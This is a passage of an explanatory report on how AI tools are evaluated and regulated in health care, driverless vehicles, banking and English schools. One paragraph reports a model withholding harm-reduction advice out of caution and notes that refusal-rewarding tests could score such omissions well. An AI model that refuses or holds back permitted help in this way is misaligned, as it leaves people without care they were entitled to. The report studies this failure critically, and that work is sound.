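Writing down the limit before testing is sensible, because a company then can't so easily choose one that its product happens to meet. But the guide contains no limits of its own. By the rule of three, the company would need 30,000 test conversations without a failure to show that it meets a limit of one in 10,000. A competitor that chose a limit of one in 100 would need only 300 and would also be following the guide. The institute acknowledges that criteria for how much safety is enough are still underdeveloped, particularly in health care.

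The guide also leaves open how much each kind of evidence is worth, from exam questions to monitoring in real clinics. One of its suggestions for comparing models is MedQA, the exam benchmark whose scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did in the British trial of symptom chatbots.

### Exam questions and graded conversations

Exam questions are the easiest evidence to gather because they have agreed answers and a computer can mark thousands of them quickly. A model that fails them shouldn't give medical advice. But a pass is no longer very informative, because leading models have more or less mastered these tests. A model may even pass without using the information in the question. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which models scored well on exam questions about medical images without receiving the images.

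HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to real use. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria written by doctors. A language model checks which criteria a response meets and adds or subtracts points. The response's score is its total divided by the maximum possible, and the benchmark score is the average over all conversations.

A HealthBench score, like the average score of the health chatbot in Singapore, can hide a dangerous mistake, even when it covers a single response. Suppose someone describes sudden chest pain, and the criteria give 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and a total of 20 points for other qualities, such as a clear explanation. A response that meets every criterion except the one about the ambulance scores 20/30, or 0.67, which is well above the 0.479 that GPT-4.1 averaged on the whole benchmark.

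Criteria from one country may also be wrong for another. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, translated the conversations into Japanese and had GPT-4.1 answer them in Japanese. Its overall score fell slightly, to 0.446. Accuracy fell from 0.604 to 0.536, but instruction following fell much further, from 0.631 to 0.395. The researchers think this larger drop was partly because the grader applied the English criteria too literally and marked down good Japanese answers. A Japanese open-source model, LLM-jp-3.1, did far worse, averaging −0.062, which means it lost more points than it gained.

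The team also used another language model to assess which parts of the benchmark suited Japan. It rated 82% of the conversations as needing no changes, but the grading criteria as directly usable in only 39% of cases. Emergency numbers, approved drugs and clinical guidelines differ between countries. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from a model's judgements, but they suggest that countries can share most of the conversations if their own doctors revise the grading criteria.

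Graded conversations are useful for comparing models and finding the subjects in which they are weak. OpenAI reports that its models' performance doubled between GPT-4o and o3, both now old, so a fixed pass mark can quickly become too easy. The score also doesn't measure what a patient does after reading the answer.

### Counting harmful errors

NOHARM, a benchmark built by Wu and colleagues, measures how often a model makes serious mistakes, which matters more to a safety regulator than the average quality of its answers. They started with real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered the details to protect patients' privacy. The benchmark has 100 cases in ten specialties, plus ten variants of each case with changes that shouldn't affect the advice.

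For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. The lists contained 4,249 actions in total, and three doctors rated each one from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it that way.

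The current version of the study compares 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Potentially severe errors appeared in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools did best. All the models did worse on the variants, even though the right advice was the same.

Wu and colleagues calculated that a doctor who did nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, which is worse than any of the models. So even a flawed model could help where the alternative is no advice. But a doctor who consulted a system with a 2.9% error rate on ten such cases a week, and followed its advice exactly, would still make about 15 potentially severe errors a year.

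These rates depend on how the team scored the answers. Requiring three doctors to agree lowers the number of severe errors counted. But the automatic grader often counts an action as missing if the model only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a competent doctor might do anyway. The benchmark is better evidence of which systems are safer than of how many patients any of them would injure.

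Omissions are easy to miss in a general safety test because saying less usually looks safer. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from what a model leaves out on a scale of 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. If GPT-5.2 held back out of caution, a baseline test that rewards refusals might have given it a good mark for the same answers.

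Expert review is slow, so researchers are using language models to grade answers. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes using several models as a jury. In NOHARM, the automatic grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other (0.80 and 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). That level of agreement is good enough for matching an answer to a list that experts have already rated, but it doesn't show that a model could replace those experts.

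### Doctors with written cases

A model's effect on care depends partly on whether doctors catch its errors and follow its good advice. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a randomised study with 101 American generalist doctors. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked.

The doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored lower than the leading models alone. They often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions. Those who used AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it. Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have produced better plans than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 wrote.

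Simulated use is a quick way to find problems in how people use a product without putting a patient at risk. It can't show whether the doctor would have asked the patient the right questions, because the case description already contains the answers. Using a language model to play the patient doesn't fully solve this, since the simulated patients in the British trial did better than the real people.

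### Trials in clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Its tool, AI Consult, sends clinicians' notes to a language model in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red warning before they continue, but they make the final decision.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the research team included employees of OpenAI and Penda. Independent doctors read a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When GPT-4.1 reviewed visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%. This larger estimate is a reason to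 be careful about using models to grade work that other models have helped with.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomised trial, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result slightly favoured the tool, but this could easily be chance. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

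A study in Nigeria helps explain why better notes might not lead to better health. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 health workers see 660 patients at two clinics. The health workers wrote a care plan, got feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The researchers used only 491 patients for this comparison because of an early mistake in the order of the plans. They also had laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections.

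The table compares what reviewers saw in the notes with what researchers learned from the patients.

| Study | Evidence from the notes | Evidence from patients |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% not feeling better with AI and 4.3% without, not a significant difference |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | 1.7 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan | No significant difference in treatment failure |
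| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | Academic doctors preferred the plans written with AI | Doctors who examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory results were mixed |

One explanation is that most patients in primary care get better anyway. When treatment works for 98% of people, even a good tool has little room to improve the result. This may well be true in Kenya, but it doesn't explain the Nigerian result, because the original plans there had serious deficiencies for the tool to fix.

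The other explanation is that the notes omit what the health worker failed to notice, so neither the model nor a reviewer who has only the notes can take it into account. If a child has meningitis but nobody records the stiff neck, the model can make the diagnosis fit the notes better, and a reviewer will approve it even though it misses the meningitis. Missing information was only part of the problem in Nigeria, though, because the model's feedback improved only slightly when the researchers gave it the symptoms that the doctor had recorded.

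A trial that finds no average benefit can still include several patients whom the tool helped. According to Michigan Public (2026), a clinician in Kenya credited AI Consult with helping her recognise a condition in a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

Trials are the best evidence of whether a product helps, but most are too small to settle questions about rare harm. In the Kenyan trial, 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went into hospital. Suppose the tool really cuts such events by a quarter, from 0.36% of patients to 0.27%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

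n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 61,000 patients

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. That is roughly 122,000 patients in all, more than twelve times as many as the trial enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues also say that more than 100,000 would be necessary, and they warn against reading their result as proof that the tool is as safe as ordinary care.

### Monitoring in service

Monitoring can reveal harms too rare for a trial to detect and show that a product got worse after an update. It is weaker at establishing causes. During the first Penda study, for example, the share of visits in the AI group that started with a red signal fell from 45% to 35%. Clinicians may have learned to practise better medicine, as Korom and colleagues suggest, or may just have learned to write notes that triggered fewer red signals.

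Small audits are not very reassuring either. Penda checked 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. In the later trial, experts who reviewed 1,000 outputs with red warnings judged 1.1% of the advice unsafe and inappropriate, and another 3.1% somewhat so. The versions and samples differ, but if 1.1% of outputs were unsafe, an audit of 100 would find none about a third of the time.

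Users can't report omissions they don't know about, so it would help if experts regularly examined a random sample of patients, as the doctors did in Nigeria, instead of only reviewing their notes.

### Which software counts as a device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, so the evidence a company needs depends heavily on whether its software counts as one. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

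- It doesn't process medical images or certain signals and patterns, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

The clinic's summariser would probably meet these conditions if doctors can easily check each summary against the records. A symptom chatbot for patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, which covers only software that advises health professionals. But a general chatbot may not count as a medical device if its maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment.

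The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026 and now generally won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a professional a single recommendation, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the four conditions. This can include generative AI, according to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a tool that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary and suggest a diagnosis. If the tool analysed the scan directly, it would still be a device.

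The condition about independent review is the exemption's weak point because professionals, like the loan officer with 96 seconds per application, may not catch mistakes. The health workers in Nigeria followed about a third of the model's recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. In the Kenyan trial, experts thought clinicians correctly decided whether to follow a red warning in only 28% of cases. Most of these health workers and clinicians were not doctors. American doctors might do better, but a company that relies on this exemption should have to show that they do.

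### Evidence for generative AI devices

If generative AI counts as a device, its maker has to satisfy the ordinary device rules. As of December 2026, the FDA has no final guidance on what evidence would be enough for this kind of device. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so there are few precedents. In January, the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, so companies have less guidance than they did a year ago.

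In August the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with some ideas for filling the gap. It would classify risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. A tool that explains a test result to a patient would rank lower on independence than one that orders treatment.

AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* outlines the evidence the agency has in mind. A device's maker would assess its competence with benchmarks and confirm the results clinically before sale, then monitor the device in proportion to its risk. This combination is sensible because benchmarks can show little about patients. The important question is how much clinical confirmation a device would need. The tool in Nigeria might have passed a review of 200 notes but failed an examination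 of 200 patients.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the paper isn't even draft guidance. It contains 26 questions and has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay useful products. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their own products.

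The gap is widest in mental health. An FDA advisory committee discussed clinical evidence for AI products in November 2025. Experts wanted the agency to treat products that people buy for themselves differently from those that a clinician prescribes and supervises, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*. As of late September 2026, none of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices was a generative AI product for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from an app company. The authorised products are narrow prescription treatments, such as the app Motivista, which is for some symptoms of schizophrenia and isn't conversational AI.

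As in the EU, a company may be able to avoid the extra evidence by describing its product differently, for example as a friendly companion instead of a treatment for depression. A useful trial of such a chatbot would follow users for months, because dependence and isolation develop slowly. It would also look separately at people in crisis, since the average user might feel a little better while a few became much worse.

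### Can trials keep up with new models?

Developers replace their models every few months, so a trial's results may apply to a model that hardly anyone still uses. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" for this reason. A larger trial would make the problem worse, because at the rate they enrolled patients, it would take about three years to reach the 122,000 needed to study deaths and hospital stays.

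But as with the British trial, much of the delay came after the researchers had their data. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their patients in 12 weeks and followed each one for two weeks. The journal received the paper in December 2025, about five months after enrolment ended, and accepted it the following June. A regulator could have asked for the main results long before the paper was accepted.

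A regulator could also let approval cover new versions of a model, on the condition that the product keeps meeting certain limits. The maker would test each new version on a fixed set of cases, including some unpublished ones, and compare its severe errors with those of the old version. If the new version passed, it would go to a few clinics first, with a rule for switching back if patients did worse. Some regulators already allow companies to agree plans for such changes in advance.

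Safety limits have to be set before the results are known. The Kenyan trial had no set limit for how much worse the tool could be and still count as safe. If a regulator had decided in advance to accept up to three more treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the tool would have passed, because the plausible range ended at one more per 1,000.

This approach is weak because it relies on quick tests to predict what happens to patients, and so far they haven't done so reliably. A new version might mention more of the right actions in NOHARM but write such long answers that busy clinicians stop reading them, so it would pass the fixed cases and still make care worse. For products with serious risks, the quick tests therefore need to be checked occasionally against outcomes in real patients.

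Doing those checks during routine care could make them faster. Penda's clinics have more than 1,000 visits a day. If Penda randomly gave each new version to half of its clinicians, and could include and follow up every patient, it could reach 122,000 patients in about four months instead of three years. It would take longer in practice because some patients would be ineligible or refuse, but the comparison could continue from one version to the next.

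Some findings from a trial also still apply after the model is replaced. Penda designed AI Consult so that GPT-4o could be replaced with another model. During testing, Penda learned that warnings came too late if they appeared only when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory, because the clinician had often already explained the plan. That will still be true with a better model. But if the next version orders tests on its own, Penda will need a new trial, because clinicians could overrule the tool in the old one.

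## Road vehicles, banking and schools: three other kinds of sector evaluation

A health regulator can ask for a trial comparing recovery rates in patients who get an AI tool and patients who don't. Regulators of cars, banks and schools rarely have evidence like that. Fatal road accidents are too rare to measure in a short trial, a bank may wait years to learn whether it judged a borrower correctly, and a child's learning or loneliness changes slowly.

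Road regulators combine accident rates, scenario tests and a written argument that the vehicle is safe. Bank supervisors examine how a bank checks its own models. England's education department publishes a list of what a product for pupils should and shouldn't do.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

The main harm people fear from a driverless car is a crash that kills or injures someone, and the obvious way to measure the danger is to let the car drive and count. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far it would have to go. American roads at the time had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the driverless cars have no fatal accident at all, the reasoning behind the 3/n bound gives the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher:

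n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Even a safe car could easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

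Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites an estimate from RAND, the research institute where Kalra and Paddock worked, that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. The paper argues that this estimate, like similar ones from the companies Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for a run without deaths.

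Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale, so developers and regulators would also need other methods.

### What driverless fleets have shown so far

The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the distance in the 2016 calculation, but most of it was driven after regulators had let the cars carry passengers, so it couldn't inform that decision.

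The best independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The table shows it alongside Waymo's own figures.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Places | Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin |
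| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways | Human drivers in the same places and years, 222 billion miles |
| Crashes a person would typically report to the police | Not in the main comparison | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Not given |

The agreement on injuries is reassuring because the researchers prepared the data differently. IIHS removed hundreds of duplicate records, then judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported, and found that only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Companies report very small bumps, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, so comparing the raw numbers would make driverless cars look worse relative to human drivers than they are. Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. *Comparison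 of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, reported an earlier comparison at 56.7 million miles.

Waymo's figure for the worst crashes implies only about three crashes with a serious injury or death over 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't explain a gap that large. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would normally produce nine such crashes, that would still be about 85% fewer than human drivers would have had. But the count may rise, because Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" until it gets the police report it needs to count a crash in this category. The category also combines deaths with serious injuries. Drivers at the 2016 rate would have had only about three deaths over the same distance, so there is still little evidence on deaths alone.

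The size of the reduction also depends on the human drivers in the comparison. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The human rates Waymo uses for comparison are 6.71 and 1.95, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. IIHS, which counted a wider range of crashes over an earlier period, found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco. In Austin it found 4% more, though from a small sample.

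Waymo matches the human drivers by location, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, and its data include little driving in snow. The comparison group also contains drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis have made these cities' roads safer, but a regulator might reasonably want a machine to do better than an average that includes drunk drivers.

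These results apply to one company. Developers have to report crashes to the US road safety agency, NHTSA, but not their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes it. Crash rates therefore can't be calculated for Cruise and Zoox, which had 50 and 10 crashes respectively that IIHS thought serious enough to report. Requiring developers to report mileage would be a cheap improvement, and it would stop a company from withholding the figure when its safety record gets worse.

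### The "competent and careful" driver

New United Nations rules set a stricter standard, requiring an automated driving system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules apply to systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including those that let a person look away from the road but require them to take over when asked. They don't cover driver assistance such as lane keeping.

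Two legal instruments on automated driving have much the same technical content. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan, South Korea and the EU's members, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries in that group are expected to begin a national process to adopt some or all of it, but they can decline if they explain why.

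*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved the rules on 24 June 2026. The binding regulation is not yet in force, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Under a formal notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

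A manufacturer has to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence, and show that it has a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, because no single method is enough. Simulation can repeat a rare situation thousands of times with small changes, but the simulated sensors may perform better than real ones. Track tests use real sensors and brakes but involve few unexpected situations. Vehicles do meet such situations on real roads, but testers can't produce them on demand.

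The approval authority reviews the safety case and checks whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover what the car could reasonably encounter. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars, record safety data and report serious events. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules depend more on these elements than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

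So the limit is a description of a driver, and whether a system meets it can depend heavily on how the manufacturer interprets that description. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour. An automated system that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes hard needs about 17 metres to stop. A person who reacts in one second needs about 26. The system does better than an alert person driving at the same speed, although it still hits the child. But a careful driver might have slowed to 20 miles an hour because of the van, and would then have stopped in just under 15 metres.

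A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers use a model of a reference driver, a description of good behaviour, or a combination, and would not presume any approach to be better. This flexibility is understandable for such varied vehicles, but it means two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same car. A guidance document has been submitted for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

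The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles and, as first issued, suggested an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is one death per 250 million miles. A manufacturer would need to drive about 750 million miles without a death to show by driving alone that its vehicles met this limit. In practice, it would have to rely on evidence from simulation and less serious events, and the regulation allows other measures if the manufacturer can justify them.

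Near misses could provide earlier warning than deaths. At a UN working group in October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of simple measures, such as the distance to the car ahead, on data that included 1,402 crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, that distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The measure is useful for spotting a bad software update within days, but less useful for estimating how many people a fleet will kill.

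### How banks check their models

Bank supervisors dealt with models long before they dealt with chatbots. Banks use models to estimate whether borrowers will repay and how much a portfolio could lose, and to flag payments that look like money laundering. The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal banking agencies in April. It replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

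The feared harm is "model risk", which the guidance defines as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using models. A validator, someone who checks whether a model is reliable and fit for its purpose, looks at three kinds of evidence:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the design. Do the data, assumptions and method make sense for this decision?
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened.
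- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works when customers, products or the economy change.

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a bank's 10,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default within a year, but 260 do. If borrowers default independently, chance would seldom move the count by more than about 28, so the model was probably too optimistic. If a recession made many people default together, the model might have been reasonable for the economy it was built for, but the bank would still need to adjust it.

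Outcomes analysis gives stronger evidence than most AI evaluations because it compares the model's predictions with what actually happened. But the bank only sees what happens to people who get a loan. If the model wrongly rejects a good applicant, there is no repayment record to check the prediction against. Outcomes analysis can therefore miss a model that unfairly keeps people from buying a home, even though it can catch one that loses the bank money. A bank's successful validation is not evidence that its model is fair, though other American laws give applicants some protection by prohibiting discrimination in lending.

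An employee who built a model and wants it used is badly placed to reject it, so the guidance recommends "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise, independence and authority to get the model changed. Under the guidance, the quality of a review depends on its rigour, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This gives banks useful freedom, but rigour is much harder for an outsider to check than an organisation chart.

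Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use it before validation if it adds controls, such as limits on how much it uses the model. A bank that buys a model should still validate it, even if the seller keeps the code and data secret.

The guidance gives no common error limit. Each bank sets its own thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses them. The guidance isn't enforceable, so supervisors can't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

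### Generative AI in banks

A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical credit score but not a language model that reads an applicant's documents and recommends a decision. The bank's general risk management should still apply to the language model.

There is a practical reason to treat generative AI and agents separately. Validators can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults, but no later event shows whether an email drafted for a wealth manager was good. Someone has to decide what counts as a bad email, as the testers did for Standard Chartered in Singapore's pilot. That is an argument for different tests, but excluding these systems leaves a gap until someone writes them. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the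 Currency, which supervises national banks, announced that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of generative AI and agents. The bulletin also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

Bank supervisors have begun asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. By June, regulators had started to raise it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners. The OCC (2026) also has a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence" in work such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The framework covers permitted uses, human control, suppliers, testing and monitoring,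 and includes illustrative risk tiers for agents.

Bank examiners are still supervising a process. An examiner might find that a bank keeps a list of its AI agents, limits what they can do and tests them before use, without knowing how often the agents make a serious mistake.

In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents from the start. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. The rating would determine how strict the controls need to be, including those on data, fairness, human oversight, testing and changes to the system.

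Under this approach, the bank with the document-reading model would have to assess it even if nobody had agreed on a good test. That seems better than an exclusion, because supervisors most need to know about the uses they understand least. But Singapore's proposal has no common error limit either. Two banks could rate the same tool differently, and a small bank may not have anyone who can challenge a supplier's answers.

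### England's standards for AI in schools

The people at risk in a school are children, who usually can't choose the product or judge its answers. England's Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and expanded them a year later as *Generative AI: product safety standards*. The standards are mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges.

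Under the filtering standards, a filter for harmful and inappropriate content should work throughout a conversation. A tester could check this by starting with an innocent question about dieting and becoming more extreme over 30 messages, since a filter that examines each message separately might never react. The filter should also suit the pupil's age and needs, and it has to handle misspellings, other languages and images. The product should alert staff if a pupil looks for harmful material or seems to reveal that someone is hurting them.

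Other standards deal with harms that can occur even if every answer is polite and accurate. To reduce emotional dependence, a product shouldn't pretend to be a person or have feelings, and it should direct pupils towards real people for support. It also shouldn't use flattery or other tricks to keep them talking. To protect learning, it should encourage pupils to try a problem first, and it should give hints before a full answer. If a pupil is stuck on x² − 5x + 6 = 0, the product might first ask for two numbers that add up to 5 and multiply to 6.

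These are good choices of subject, and a general safety test would probably miss most of them, but they are much harder to measure than a default rate. Suppose pupils who practise with an AI tutor get 80% of their exercises right, compared with 60% for pupils who use a textbook. On a test without help a week later, the tutor group scores 50% and the textbook group scores 55%. A supplier that reported only the practice marks would present a harmful product as a success. The later test costs little, so it would make sense to require it for products that claim to teach.

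The standards set no numerical limit for filtering, and a word such as "reliable" can cover very different failure rates. If 1,000 pupils at a school each send 10 messages a day for 190 days, and one message in 1,000 is a request for something harmful, there will be 1,900 harmful requests a year. A filter that stops 99% of them would let 19 through. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the 19 answers contain, and the supplier and the school may disagree.

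The standards don't require a product to have a licence or pass an official test before sale, so compliance mostly depends on suppliers' own accounts of their products. A supplier explains how its product meets the standards, including any parts that depend on another company's model, and the school decides whether the explanation is good enough. National guidance on keeping children safe, which schools must take into account, refers them to the department's work on these products. But a head teacher can't realistically test a filter in several languages or find out whether a chatbot makes lonely pupils lonelier. Having thousands of schools ask the same supplier the same questions also wastes effort. It would be better for one independent tester to do the work and publish the results for all of them.

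### A number, a process or the provider's word

| | Road vehicles | Banking | Schools in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Deaths and injuries | Mainly financial loss | Harmful content, dependence, poorer learning |
| What is measured | Crash rates, behaviour in scenarios | Predictions against outcomes, quality of controls | Product features and behaviour |
| Limit | A competent and careful driver | The bank's own thresholds | Written standards without error rates |
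| Who checks | An approval authority under the UN Regulation | The bank's validators, then supervisors | The supplier, then the school |
| After release | Monitoring and reports of serious events | Monitoring and examinations | Alerts to staff, updates, complaints |

None of these regimes sets one compulsory error rate for everybody. The EU's indicative limit for driverless vehicles comes closest. A firm limit would be easier to justify in road safety than in the other fields, because people agree on what counts as a death and there are good records of how often human drivers cause one.

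Of the three sectors, banking relies most on judging a process. This allows the same rules to cover a mortgage model and a fraud detector, and supervisors can review a bank repeatedly. The danger is that a bank can treat the paperwork as the goal, holding every meeting and completing every form for a model that was wrong from the beginning. Outcomes analysis protects against this, so the lack of an equivalent for generative AI matters a great deal.

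The school standards rely most on what providers say about their own products, but the other fields rely on it too. A bank sees only what a supplier that keeps its model secret is willing to share. American robotaxi companies decide whether to publish their mileage, and Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. Under the UN Regulation, the manufacturer writes the safety case, but an authority then reviews it and can refuse approval. Providers' claims are more reliable when a reviewer has both the expertise to question them and the power to reject the product.

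### What a general baseline would add

For cars, a baseline designed for language models would add fairly little, since it can't establish how a vehicle behaves when a child runs into the road, but it could help with how developers manage AI. Some new vehicles use a single AI model for everything from seeing the road to choosing what to do. Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that it can be difficult to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands has proposed a management system for AI in vehicles that would cover data, development, testing and changes, and presents it as a way to avoid special AI tests and new approvals when a model changes. Common rules on record keeping would be valuable, but avoiding new approvals is riskier, because an updated model might brake later in a situation that the old one handled well. The manufacturer should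 at least have to repeat the test scenarios.

Banks would gain more from a baseline. It could supply tests for invented facts, leaks of personal data and hidden instructions in documents, which the federal guidance on models doesn't cover for generative AI. It could also require the developer to give every bank the same basic information, so that banks don't each have to negotiate for it.

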